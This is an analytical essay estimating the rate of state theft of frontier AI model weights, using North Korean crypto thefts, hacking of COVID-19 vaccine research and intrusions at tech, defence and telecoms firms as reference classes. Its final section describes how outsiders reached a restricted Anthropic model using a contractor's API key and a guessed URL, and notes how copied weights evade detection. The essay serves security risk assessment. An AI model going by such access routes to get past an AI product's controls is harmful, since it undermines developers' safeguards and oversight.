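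Binance also says it stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026. That makes one success in 58, or 1.7 per cent. This overstates the usual success rate because Binance reported the attempts in its account of the one that succeeded. If 20 large exchanges had each faced 58 attempts, the thefts from Binance and Bitget would be two successes in 1,160, or less than 0.2 per cent.

### A rate for large exchanges

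We can calculate a rate from 20 large exchanges and *custodians* (companies that store cryptocurrency for others) that were in business by January 2021: Anchorage Digital, Binance, Bitfinex, bitFlyer, Bitget, BitGo, Bithumb, Bitstamp, Bybit, Coinbase, Crypto.com, Fidelity Digital Assets, Gate, Gemini, HTX, Kraken, KuCoin, MEXC, OKX and Upbit. The period from then until the end of November 2026 covers 118 firm-years.

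Investigators have linked at least five thefts from these firms to North Korea, one each from Bybit, Binance, Bitget, HTX and Upbit. Elliptic attributed the November 2023 HTX theft to North Korea. South Korean officials suspect a North Korean group stole $30 million to $36 million from Upbit in November 2025, according to CryptoNewz's *North Korea-Linked Crypto Thefts Top $2B In 2025, All-Time Haul Reaches $6.75B*. The FBI has publicly attributed the Bybit and Binance thefts to North Korea, so only those two would count under a stricter rule requiring FBI confirmation.

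| Large firms | Thefts | Firm-years | Rate per firm-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five attributed thefts | 5 | 118 | 0.042 | 0.014 to 0.099 |
| FBI attribution only | 2 | 118 | 0.017 | 0.002 to 0.061 |
| 2021 to 2024 | 1 | 80 | 0.013 | 0.0003 to 0.070 |
| 2025 to November 2026 | 4 | 38 | 0.104 | 0.028 to 0.267 |

A rate of 0.042 means that a large exchange has about a 4 per cent chance of losing money to North Korea in a year, and a 19 per cent chance over five years. The risk seems to have grown. If the rate had been constant, there would be about a 4 per cent chance of at least four of the five thefts falling in the last 23 months. That isn't strong evidence, because the point dividing the period was chosen after seeing when the thefts happened.

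The intervals are probably too narrow because they assume the thefts were independent. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) says the hackers robbed Bitget and Binance in the same way within five weeks. The list also favours firms that survived. It leaves out DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange that decided to close after losing $308 million to North Korean hackers in 2024. Adding DMM would raise the rate to 0.049, but adding a firm because hackers robbed it would bias the estimate upwards. A better list would use the largest firms of January 2021, whatever happened to them later.

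Including small firms and decentralised protocols (blockchain programs that hold or lend users' money without an ordinary company in between) probably lowers the rate. Chainalysis' counts for 2023 to 2025 average about 26 thefts a year. If 3,000 firms and protocols were at risk, the rate would be about 0.009 per firm-year, or 0.026 if there were 1,000. Both denominators are invented, and there is no agreed list of what counts as a separate protocol.

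The count for small victims is also less complete. Help Net Security's *Cryptocurrency hackers stole $2.2 billion from platforms in 2024* reports that 47 of that year's 303 known hacks were North Korean. If North Korea also carried out a tenth of the other 256, its total was about 73. Still, a higher rate for large firms makes sense, because Chainalysis finds that North Korean hackers take much larger sums than other thieves. Some protocols are also large enough to attract them. In April 2026, they took $285 million from Drift and nearly $300 million from KelpDAO.

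### Keys and model weights

A *private key* is a secret number that authorises payments from a wallet. Like model weights, a copied key can be worth billions to a thief, but neither Bybit nor Binance seems to have lost its keys. Donnelly points out that Binance's own systems signed the transactions the attacker wrote. Copying weights is therefore better compared with briefly controlling a system that can release money.

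Cryptocurrency exchanges' customers expect fast withdrawals, so exchanges keep *hot wallets*, which are online and can pay out without a person's approval. The hot wallet at the centre of the Binance theft had made 18.9 million outgoing payments. AI developers also keep weights on connected servers, but their customers need only the model's answers. A developer can therefore block large outward transfers of weights, or at least treat every one as suspicious. Weights also take longer to steal because the files are large. Copying two terabytes over a connection limited to 100 megabits a second takes about 44 hours, whereas most of the money stolen from Binance was taken in 20 minutes. These differences lower the rate of weight theft, provided that the developer limits and monitors its connections. If staff move weights between data centres every day, a theft could be harder to spot.

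The rate should also be lower for model weights, at least for North Korea, because weights bring in no money until the thief finds a buyer or enough chips and engineers to use them. The UN panel once estimated that stolen cryptocurrency supplied half the country's foreign-currency income. The lack of immediate cash value matters much less to China, which already has chips and engineers, and whose hackers have a long record of stealing technology from companies. The number and resources of the states that want weights therefore push the rate up. North Korean hackers may also try to steal weights. Chainalysis has found that they pose as recruiters for well-known AI companies as well as cryptocurrency firms, and also place IT workers under false names. The trick that worked on Binance's engineer could work on an engineer at an AI developer.

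The biggest difference between stealing cryptocurrency and stealing model weights is probably that the theft of weights is harder to detect. Intruders had been inside Binance for weeks when missing money gave them away, but copying a model leaves the original in place. The thieves can also take their time, try again after a failed transfer and keep everything they copy, since nobody can freeze it. This raises the true rate of theft but lowers the recorded rate. Suppose five AI developers each face the exchanges' annual rate of 0.042, and one theft in ten becomes public. States would then steal weights about once every five years, but the public would hear of a case only about once every fifty. The absence of a public case so far would therefore be unsurprising even if developers were at as much risk as exchanges.

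Exchanges have also had years of practice against state hackers. Binance's 57 blocked attempts suggest that the practice helps, as does a case from September 2025. A monitoring system warned the lending protocol Venus of suspicious activity 18 hours before an attack, and Venus stopped its system within 20 minutes of the theft and recovered the money within 12 hours. Losses from decentralised protocols stayed low through 2025 even as billions of dollars returned to them, though the Drift and KelpDAO thefts ended that run. Reviewers place AI developers at or just below SL3, but exchanges have no security rating that would allow a direct comparison. Exchanges do learn from one another's public disasters. AI developers can't learn this way from thefts that nobody notices, and their inexperience probably raises their rate of break-ins.

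One theft doesn't end attackers' interest in a cryptocurrency firm or an AI developer. Cryptocurrency thieves can always use more money. South Korean police blamed North Korea for a theft from Upbit in 2019, six years before the second theft there. The Binance theft came only five weeks after Bitget's, which suggests that North Korea doesn't pause after a big success. A state that has copied a model has no reason to steal the same one again, which lowers the rate of repeat thefts. But it will want the next model if it is much better, and a rival state that wants its own copy of the first model still has a reason to steal it.

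## State hacking of COVID-19 vaccine research

The coronavirus pandemic comes closer to showing what happens when a firm suddenly becomes more attractive to states than the record of cryptocurrency exchanges does, because exchanges have always held money worth stealing. Nobody had a COVID-19 vaccine at the start of 2020, but within months a small and well-known group of companies and universities held research that many governments badly wanted. Economists call such an event a *natural experiment*, because something outside researchers' control changes one condition sharply and they can compare what happened before and after. It is relevant to AI developers because their models have also gained value quickly.

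### What governments and companies reported

On 13 May 2020, FBI and CISA's *People's Republic of China (PRC) Targeting of COVID-19 Research Organizations* said that the FBI was investigating the "targeting and compromise" of American research organisations by hackers linked to China. CISA's press release (2020) was more cautious and called both the targeting and the compromise "likely". In July, Britain and Canada blamed APT29 for targeting vaccine research in the NCSC's *Advisory* (2020). The US government later held the same Russian group responsible for the SolarWinds operation. Microsoft published *Cyberattacks targeting health care must stop* (2020) in November, and in December the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems.

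| Made public | State blamed | Target | Stage reached | Basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | China | US research organisations, unnamed | Targeting and probable footholds | Two US agencies |
| July 2020 | China | Moderna and two other biotech companies | Reconnaissance | The Li and Dong indictment, unproven |
| July 2020 | Russia | Vaccine developers in the UK, US and Canada | Attempts, apparently with limited success | "Almost certainly" Russian intelligence |
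| November 2020 | Russia and North Korea | Seven companies in five countries | Attempts, most of them blocked | Microsoft, with no stated confidence level |
| November–December 2020 | North Korea | AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson, Novavax and three South Korean companies | Attempts | Anonymous sources |
| December 2020 | None officially; China and Russia in the press | EMA | Documents taken | Anonymous sources |
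| December 2020 | North Korea | An unnamed vaccine developer and a health ministry | Footholds | Kaspersky, with "high confidence" |
| February 2021 | North Korea | Pfizer | Disputed | A lawmaker's account, which South Korea's spy agency rejected |
| July 2025 | China | A research university in Texas | Researchers' emails taken | Indictment, unproven |

The case against APT29 has the most precise attribution. The NCSC was "almost certain" that APT29 belonged to Russian intelligence, which meant a probability of at least 95 per cent, according to IPWatchdog. It thought it only "highly likely" that the group intended to steal vaccine research. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian APT Crew Actively Targets #COVID19 Vaccine Developers* reports that the hackers scanned vaccine organisations' internet addresses for weaknesses and then used publicly available attack code. There was less information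 about the results, but officials suggested that the attacks had not been hugely successful, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets* (2020).

Microsoft said that its products had blocked most of the attacks it saw and that it had offered help where attacks succeeded. Fortune (2020) noted that the company didn't say how many had succeeded or how serious they were. Blocking most attacks is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Russian group was guessing passwords, sometimes with millions of rapid attempts, and one correct guess is enough to get into an account.

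North Korean hackers posed as recruiters on LinkedIn and WhatsApp and sent AstraZeneca staff job descriptions that contained malware, apparently without success, according to Fox Business' *Suspected North Korean hackers targeted coronavirus vaccine maker AstraZeneca*. The Wall Street Journal counted at least six target companies, but nobody knew whether the hackers had obtained anything useful, according to KFF's summary of its article, *North Korean Hackers Target At Least 6 Companies Working On COVID-19 Treatments*. Reuters counted at least nine health organisations, according to The Washington Times (2020). These lists overlap with each other and probably with Microsoft's seven companies, so adding them up would count some firms two or three times. Counting entries in the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker would instead understate the number of targets, because its entry *Targeting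 of companies involved in vaccine development* (2020) covers six companies as a single incident.

### How many developers lost research

Comparing how often states targeted vaccine developers with how often they succeeded requires a list of developers selected for reasons other than hacking. Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine programme, provides such a list. By August 2020 it was supporting six vaccine candidates.

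| Developer | Named as a target in the main public reports | Own systems reported breached | Vaccine documents reported accessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | Yes | No | Yes, at the EMA |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, at the EMA |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford | Yes | No | No |
| Johnson & Johnson | Yes | No | No |
| Novavax | Yes | No | No |
| Sanofi and GSK | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **4, or 5 with Pfizer** | **0, or 1 with Pfizer** | **2** |

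States therefore targeted at least four of the six developers, but there is no undisputed public report of a break-in at any of them. "Targeted" can also describe very different activities. Prosecutors didn't name Moderna, but the company confirmed that the FBI had told it about "information reconnaissance activities" by the indicted hackers. Such reconnaissance can range from probing a public website to looking for important accounts after entering a network (Claims Journal, 2020).

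The claim that North Korea stole Pfizer's vaccine information depends on one man's account of a secret briefing. Ha Tae-keung, a member of the South Korean parliament's intelligence committee, said he had seen documents that stated this. South Korea's spy agency replied that it had not named any drug company and called his comments "wrong". According to NTD's *South Korea Spy Agency Says North Korea Hackers Targeted Vaccine Tech* (2021), Ha stood by his comments and suggested that the agency was trying not to anger North Korea. He had to return the documents after the briefing, so nobody outside can check his account. It seems best to report the count both with and without Pfizer.

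The zero in the third column is weak evidence that the developers' defences held. Perhaps one in ten state intrusions into technology companies becomes public. At that rate, if hackers had broken into all six developers, there would still be a 53 per cent chance (0.9 to the sixth power) that none of the intrusions became public. If one in three became public, which is near the optimistic end of the range, the chance would be 9 per cent. The higher rate may be more realistic because the pandemic put these companies under unusual scrutiny, but a company about to ask millions of people to trust its vaccine also had a strong reason to keep quiet.

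Hackers breached at least one vaccine developer. Kaspersky found that they had entered a drug company's network on 25 September 2020 and attributed the intrusion to the North Korean group Lazarus with "high confidence", according to CyberScoop's *Pyongyang hackers eye more coronavirus research, Kaspersky says*. Kaspersky didn't name the company or its country. That company could be one of the six, as could any of the companies where the attacks that Microsoft saw succeeded, but a table of named victims can't include them.

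The list also leaves out Chinese and Russian developers. China's foreign ministry said in July 2020 that it was more worried about other countries stealing its vaccine technology than the reverse. That may be propaganda, but Western agencies would be unlikely to have announced any operations of their own.

### The breach at the regulator

The best-documented loss of vaccine research came from a regulator, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), rather than a developer's network. Pfizer's *Statement on EMA Cyberattack* reported that hackers had accessed documents from its regulatory submission on an EMA server, and that neither Pfizer's nor BioNTech's own systems had been breached in the incident. Five days later, Moderna's *Statement on Cyberattack on the European Medicines Agency* (2020) reported that the hackers had also accessed documents from its early discussions with the regulator. The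 EMA found that the hackers had entered only one IT application and had mainly looked for other organisations' COVID-19 data.

DutchNews' *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020) reports that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) discovered the breach because a staff member's account was logging in at unusual times. The Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* later reported that there had been two intrusions. According to the newspaper, as relayed by Gizmodo, Chinese hackers got in through a German university in the first half of 2020. Russian hackers followed later that year, exploited flaws in the agency's two-step login and had access for more than a month. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and the EMA had not accused anyone.

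The breach of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) exposed documents belonging to Pfizer and Moderna, but a count of intrusions into the two companies would not include it. An estimate of the rate of theft therefore has to include losses through regulators, suppliers and partners. AI developers have a similar exposure if they keep model weights on a cloud company's servers or give outsiders access for testing.

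### More attacks or more detection

Reports of state hacking against medical researchers increased in 2020. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2025), an academic study of state-linked campaigns, finds a spike in campaigns against healthcare and research organisations during the pandemic. But the pandemic probably also made such hacking more likely to be detected and disclosed.

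Suppose that before the pandemic, defenders detected 30 per cent of intrusions into drug companies and 20 per cent of those became public, so the public heard of 6 per cent. If extra help and attention raised these figures to 50 and 40 per cent, the public would hear of 20 per cent. Recorded intrusions would then more than triple even if the actual number stayed the same, and a tenfold rise in recorded intrusions would mean only about a threefold rise in actual ones. These percentages are invented, but changes of this size are plausible given how much help the sector received.

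Microsoft offered its threat-notification service, AccountGuard, to health organisations working on COVID-19 in April 2020. By November, 195 health care and human rights organisations had enrolled, and the service covered 1.7 million health-related email accounts. In Britain, the NCSC moved experts to the health sector and scanned a million of the health service's internet addresses for weaknesses (NCSC, 2020). About 200 of the 723 incidents it handled in the year to August 2020 were related to the coronavirus, though that number includes crime. Its total rose to 777 the following year, which the NCSC attributed partly to its own work to identify threats.

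The best before-and-after evidence follows the same hackers over time, because better protection for hospitals and drug companies shouldn't much affect how often researchers see a particular group's infrastructure. In Global Security Mag's *NCSC report on APT group CozyBear* (2020), a Kaspersky researcher says that WellMess, the malware APT29 used against vaccine developers, had been active only sporadically since 2018, but that Kaspersky noticed an increase in March 2020, four months before the NCSC advised everyone to look for it. This supports a real increase but doesn't show how large it was, because WellMess is only one piece of malware and was used against many kinds of target.

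A separate argument rests on what the hackers' managers asked for. Prosecutors allege in the US Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* that Xu Zewei, a contractor in Shanghai, told a Chinese intelligence officer on 19 February 2020 that he had broken into a research university in Texas. Three days later, the officer told him to get into the mailboxes of virologists and immunologists working on COVID-19, and Xu later confirmed that he had their contents. If the allegations are true, better detection can't account for this case. An officer gave an instruction that would have made no sense two months earlier, and did so before most of the extra defensive help arrived. (The US Department of Justice announced the charges only in July 2025, more than five years after the theft.)

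Publicity also seems to have influenced whom the hackers targeted. Oxford Analytica's *COVID-19 alters focus of cyberespionage* reports that by April 2020 an FBI official had noted more reconnaissance and intrusions against institutions that had publicly said they were working on COVID-19. Hackers allegedly began reconnaissance against Moderna in January, the same month the company announced its vaccine candidate. The FBI and CISA advised organisations to assume that press coverage of their research would bring more attacks.

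None of this gives a reliable figure for the increase. A better test would compare vaccine developers with similar drug companies that used the same security products but did no COVID-19 research. If attacks rose sixfold on the developers and twofold on the others, better detection and a general rise in hacking could explain the doubling, leaving a threefold increase due to the vaccine research. Microsoft and other vendors probably have the data for this, but nobody seems to have published it.

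### Hackers reassigned from other targets

Several states apparently used existing hacking teams to target vaccine research. People who investigated the AstraZeneca attempts told Reuters that the same North Korean campaign had previously focused on defence companies and media organisations. Google's *How we're tackling evolving online threats* describes several North Korean groups "shifting their targeting" towards COVID-19 researchers and drug companies in September 2020. Kaspersky found that malware from Lazarus's breach of the health ministry that October infected computers in the same way as malware the group had used against cryptocurrency businesses.

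States can quickly reassign hackers to vaccine research because their tools and skills carry over. A fake job offer works on a vaccine scientist much as it does on an engineer at an exchange. The hackers can move on to other targets just as quickly. Prosecutors say that within a year of the alleged theft in Texas, Xu was exploiting flaws in Microsoft's email servers, and that his victims included a law firm whose mailboxes he searched for information about US policymakers.

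When a newly valuable group of targets is small, reassigning a few hacking teams to it can greatly raise its intrusion rate. Suppose 100 teams each break into three organisations a year, spread evenly over 10,000 possible targets. Each target then faces 0.03 intrusions a year. If 20 of the teams switch to 50 vaccine organisations and succeed as often there, the rate for those organisations rises 40-fold, to 1.2 a year. The rate for the other targets falls by about a fifth, and the total number of intrusions doesn't change. These numbers are invented, and the 1.2 would be lower if the vaccine organisations were better defended. But a firm's risk can rise in the same way, much faster than a state's hacking capacity, so an average from years when the firm was less interesting could be far too low.

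Reassignment also complicates the comparison with other drug companies. If hackers switched from those companies to vaccine developers, part of the measured gap between the two groups would come from fewer attacks on the other companies.

### What the stolen research was worth

There is little sign that stolen data helped any country make a vaccine. Russia approved Sputnik V in August 2020, before its hackers reportedly entered the EMA, so documents from that breach can't have shaped the vaccine's design. APT29's earlier attacks might have helped, but no public evidence shows that they did. China's most widely used vaccines, from Sinopharm and Sinovac, contained inactivated virus, a much older technology than the mRNA in Pfizer's and Moderna's. China didn't approve an mRNA vaccine of its own until March 2023. If its hackers obtained useful mRNA research in 2020, that research evidently wasn't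 enough for China to copy the vaccines quickly.

The South China Morning Post reported that health experts thought North Korea might be more interested in selling stolen data than in developing a vaccine. No public evidence of such a sale has emerged. Governments could still have benefited in less visible ways, for example by learning early how well a rival's vaccine worked or when a regulator was likely to approve it.

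The only visible use of the stolen material was a leak in January 2021, when documents and emails from the EMA appeared online. The EMA said that individual emails were authentic, but that the hackers had selected and combined messages from different users and added titles in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. The Dutch Ministry of Health concluded in *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet* that the leak had so far not damaged Dutch people's trust in vaccines.

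Vaccine documents are hard to exploit because the thief still needs production lines, specialised ingredients, trained staff and clinical trials. States tried to steal them anyway, so they are apparently willing to attempt a theft without a high chance of using what they steal. Model weights are easier to use, at least for a state with enough chips, so such a state has even less reason to hold back.

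## Which kinds of firm are comparable to frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers have only a few years of history, and the vaccine developers' experience suggests that even a long history can be a poor predictor of break-ins once a firm's work suddenly gains value. Any estimate therefore has to rely mostly on data from other firms, and it will depend on which firms are chosen.

A company such as OpenAI belongs to many reference classes, and counting intrusions more accurately doesn't settle which class's rate applies to it. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it affects not only theories that define probability as a frequency within some group, but most other interpretations of probability as well. Hájek proposed treating conditional probabilities as basic. The chance of an intrusion given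 that a firm is a chipmaker, or given that it is a software company, can then have a definite value without there being a single correct chance for OpenAI. An analyst should always state the class along with the rate, and preferably give rates for several classes.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* makes a more optimistic case for statistical methods, but only where someone makes many predictions at once. A bank that scores a million borrowers can check its predictions across many overlapping groups and correct them where they are wrong, but these methods can't settle the probability for one borrower. There are perhaps five or ten frontier AI developers, so estimating their risk is much more like estimating it for one borrower.

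Narrowing the reference class usually makes the estimated rate more relevant but less reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software companies suffered 40 state intrusions in 2,000 firm-years, a rate of 0.02 per firm-year. If 30 of those firm-years and three of the intrusions belonged to companies whose main product governments want, the rate in the narrower class is 0.1. These companies are probably more like an AI developer, but if one of the three intrusions was wrongly attributed to a state, the rate would fall to 0.067.

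### What makes a firm comparable

Five properties of a firm seem most likely to change how often states break in, or how often the public hears about it.

How many attempts a firm faces depends partly on how valuable its technology is to states. Past theft attempts are better evidence of that value than the firm's market value, because a supermarket chain can be worth more than a missile designer. It also matters how easily the technology can be copied and then used. The number of firms that hold the same technology can raise or lower the rate of break-ins, since a sole holder faces every attempt, but hackers with ten possible targets can try them all and rob the weakest. Security maturity, meaning how well established a firm's defences are, affects how many attempts succeed. How visible a loss is strongly affects the recorded rate but has less effect on the true rate.

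| Class | Value to a state | Copying and using the asset | Holders | Security maturity | Visibility of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | High and rising | Large files; usable by anyone with enough chips and engineers | A handful | At or just below SL3, by outside reviews | Low |
| Chip companies | High | Designs copy easily, factories don't | Few at the leading edge | Mixed | Low |
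| Cloud and software companies | High, often as a route to customers | Code and keys copy easily | A few very large ones | Good on average, with gaps | Moderate, because customers may notice |
| Security vendors | High, mostly as a route to customers | Code and keys copy easily | Dozens | Good | Moderate |
| Defence contractors | Very high | Designs copy easily but take years to build | Few for each weapon | Good at large firms, weaker at suppliers | Low, and often secret |
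| Telecoms operators | High for call records | Needs continuing access | A few in each country | Mixed, with much old equipment | Low |

These ratings are judgements, and no class of firm matches frontier AI developers on every criterion. Cryptocurrency firms differ most in visibility, and vaccine developers differ most in how hard the stolen material was to use. Cloud, software and security companies are the closest match for the kind of asset, because their code and keys are useful as soon as someone copies them. Chip companies are a better match for strategic value. Telecoms operators are the weakest match in the table, because spies want a continuing supply of their data rather than a single file.

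### Intrusions at comparable firms

| Firm | Stage reached | Who noticed | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXP, from 2017 | Chip designs and emails taken | Investigators of another victim's breach | November 2023 |
| QinetiQ North America, from 2007 | Large amounts of military research taken | US Navy investigators, at first | 2011 to 2013 |
| Google, 2009 | Intellectual property taken | Google | January 2010 |
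| Microsoft, 2023 | Customers' emails taken with a stolen key | The US State Department | July 2023 |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Executives' emails taken, source code accessed | Microsoft | January 2024 |
| RSA, 2011 | Secrets behind customers' login tokens taken | RSA | March 2011 |
| FireEye, 2020 | Hacking tools used for client tests taken | FireEye | December 2020 |
| F5, from about 2023 | Source code taken | F5 | October 2025 |
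| US telecoms operators, by 2024 | Call records and some calls taken | Partly US agencies | Autumn 2024 |

Hackers entered the network of the Dutch chipmaker NXP in October 2017 and stayed until early 2020, according to the Dutch newspaper *NRC*. They used staff passwords leaked from other websites and got past the two-step login by changing the phone numbers on accounts. Every few weeks they looked for new data and uploaded it in encrypted archives to ordinary cloud-storage services. The intrusion came to light when investigators for the airline Transavia saw the same hackers communicating with NXP's internet addresses.

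NXP said the theft had done no material damage because its designs were too complex to replicate easily. The company had an interest in saying so, but the point is reasonable, and it wouldn't apply to model weights.

A count of named companies that a state is confirmed to have hacked would leave out the following incidents at other chip companies. In 2020 the Taiwanese security company CyCraft reported that suspected Chinese hackers had broken into at least seven chip companies in Taiwan, but it didn't name the companies. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, disclosed a limited intrusion in 2015. Press reports blamed China, but ASML said it could not confirm who was responsible. The best-known theft from TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, came to light in 2025 and involved current and former employees, one of whom had moved to Tokyo Electron, a TSMC supplier.

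QinetiQ North America made military robots and other equipment for the Pentagon. A Navy investigator warned the company in December 2007 that data was leaving two employees' laptops, but the hackers kept coming back until 2010. Outsiders know the details only because activists, in an unrelated theft, stole the emails of HBGary, a security company that QinetiQ had hired, and published them in 2011. Bloomberg used the emails in a long account in 2013.

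In mid-December 2009, Google noticed an attack that was part of a campaign later known as Operation Aurora. It disclosed the attack unusually quickly, announcing on 12 January 2010 that hackers in China had stolen intellectual property. *The New York Times* later reported that this included code from the system that controls users' passwords. Google also found that the campaign had targeted at least 20 other large companies, most of which kept quiet. An analyst counting announcements would have found one victim of the campaign, when there were probably many.

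The 2023 theft from Microsoft is perhaps the closest parallel to a theft of weights. Chinese hackers obtained a *signing key*, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to prove that a login is genuine, and used it to forge logins to the mailboxes of 22 organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had got the key. Nobody noticed the copying, and the theft was discovered only when the hackers used the key, because the State Department had paid for detailed logs and set an alert on them. A thief could run stolen weights in its own data centre without touching the developer's systems again, so no customer would be able to raise the alarm.

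The next intrusion at Microsoft began in late November 2023, when the Russian group behind the SolarWinds operation guessed the password to an old test account that had no two-step login. The group used the account to reach senior executives' emails, and Microsoft discovered the intrusion seven weeks later. Two months after its first announcement, Microsoft added that the hackers had also accessed source code, so first reports can understate the stage an intrusion reached.

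States have broken into security vendors, even though these firms presumably have better defences than most companies. At RSA, an employee opened a spreadsheet that exploited a previously unknown flaw, and within months hackers used stolen secrets for RSA's login tokens in an attack on Lockheed Martin. FireEye caught its intruders because someone had registered a second phone for an employee's two-step login. It then investigated and exposed the whole SolarWinds operation, which none of the thousands of other organisations with the infected software had done. A less skilled victim would probably have missed the clue, so security vendors may have a higher recorded rate of break-ins partly because they are better at noticing them.

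In the telecoms case, known as Salt Typhoon, Chinese hackers entered at least nine American operators. Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, said a single administrator's account at one operator had given them access to more than 100,000 routers. The hackers could follow calls and messages, and reached systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Jen Easterly, who then led the US cyber agency CISA, said the agency had first seen the hackers on government networks, which helped investigators uncover the wider campaign.

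### A count from a fixed list

These cases show what states can do to capable firms. They can't be used to estimate a rate, because well-known cases include only firms that were hacked. To do that, an analyst should choose the firms, the period and the rule for including an intrusion before looking at which firms were hacked.

One workable version takes five large American firms in each class, chosen by their revenue in 2014, and follows them from 2015 to 2024. Stopping there leaves almost two years for late discoveries. An intrusion counts if hackers got a foothold in the firm's own systems and the firm or a government publicly blamed a state. Several rules settle the awkward cases:

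- Self-spreading malware such as WannaCry, which North Korea released in 2017, doesn't count.
- Installing the infected SolarWinds update doesn't count unless the hackers then went further.
- Thefts by employees don't count.
- A business that another company buys stays on the list, but Sprint leaves it in April 2020, when it merged into T-Mobile.

| Class | Firms | Firm-years | Known state intrusions | Firms affected |
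|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Broadcom, Intel, Micron, Qualcomm, Texas Instruments | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud and software | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | 50 | 3 | 1 |
| Security vendors | F5, FireEye, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks, Symantec | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Defence contractors | Boeing, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Telecoms operators | AT&T, CenturyLink (now Lumen), Sprint, T-Mobile, Verizon | 45 | 3 | 3 |
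| **Total** | **25 firms** | **245** | **8** | **6** |

All three cloud and software cases are intrusions into Microsoft. Two are in the table above, and the other was earlier, in 2020, when the SolarWinds hackers viewed some of its source code. The telecoms cases are Salt Typhoon's intrusions into AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The list has eight known intrusions in 245 firm-years, or about 0.033 per firm per year. A fuller search of court records and company filings might add a few.

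Suppose an analyst starts from famous breaches instead. The firms in this section with a confirmed intrusion in the same ten years are NXP, Microsoft, FireEye, F5, AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. Together they had nine intrusions in 70 firm-years, a rate of 0.13, which is about four times as high. Because this method selects only firms with at least one intrusion, the rate over ten years can't fall below 0.1, even if intrusions are extremely rare among firms in general.

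Choosing firms for the fixed list by their size in 2014 reduces this bias but can't remove it, because anyone drawing up a list today is influenced by what they already know. Telecoms operators, for example, attract attention as a class largely because of Salt Typhoon, and leaving them out lowers the rate to 0.025. The case counts also depend on how firms are classified. F5 sells equipment that manages and protects network traffic, so it could reasonably count as a network equipment maker, and moving it to that class would halve the number of cases among security vendors.

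The inclusion rule makes a similar difference. Reuters reported in 2018, citing anonymous sources, that the Chinese group APT10 had breached IBM, which said it had no evidence that sensitive data was compromised. The security company Avast found that the hackers behind the infected CCleaner program had placed further malware on a machine at Intel, but no government has formally blamed a state. T-Mobile says it stopped the Salt Typhoon hackers before they reached anything sensitive. Counting all three would raise the total to 11 and the rate to 0.045.

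The zeros probably don't reflect a lack of interest from states. States have pursued American defence contractors for decades, and the Senate's inquiry found that even the military heard about only a tenth of the known intrusions into its transport contractors. Large defence firms report many incidents to the Pentagon, which doesn't publish them. Among chipmakers, the NXP intrusion took six years to become public, so one that began in 2021 could easily still be secret. Because the table counts only publicly known intrusions, a class of firms that keeps its intrusions secret will look safer than one that is better protected but discloses more.

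### AI developers' own record

By early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. That record is short, covering about 19 firm-years across OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI since the start of 2023, and a theft of weights would be hard to notice.

In the best-known break-in at an AI developer, in early 2023, a hacker entered an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. According to *The New York Times*, the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI, because it believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. That may well be right, but the only known attribution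 is the company's own. The case stayed secret for more than a year, until the *Times* revealed it in July 2024.

A suspected state group has also tried to break into OpenAI. In October 2024, the company reported that hackers it believed to be based in China had posed as ChatGPT users with a technical problem and emailed malware to its employees. Its filters stopped the messages before they reached corporate inboxes. Nobody has published how many similar attempts there have been.

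A small group from a private online chat channel got access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Next Web, which relayed a Bloomberg report of 21 April 2026. Anthropic had released the model, which has strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations. The group guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the guess drew on information other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models.

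*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises a later, somewhat different account from Anthropic, in which contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an *API key*, a password that lets software use a model. The two accounts are compatible if the group used the key to get access and guessed where to find the model. The group could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but it didn't get the weights or any customer data.

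Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but detection was slow and seems to have depended on the intruders giving Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. A state's hackers would have had strong reason to keep quiet and might have gone on using the model for much longer. As in the vaccine regulator's breach, the weak point was a partner's system rather than the developer's main one.

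Some model weights have already leaked through partners, although no state seems to have been involved. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of an older model. The public learned of both leaks because the leakers published the files, which a spy would not do. Neither model was as closely guarded as a leading model is today, but both cases show that an authorised user can leak weights without anyone breaking in.

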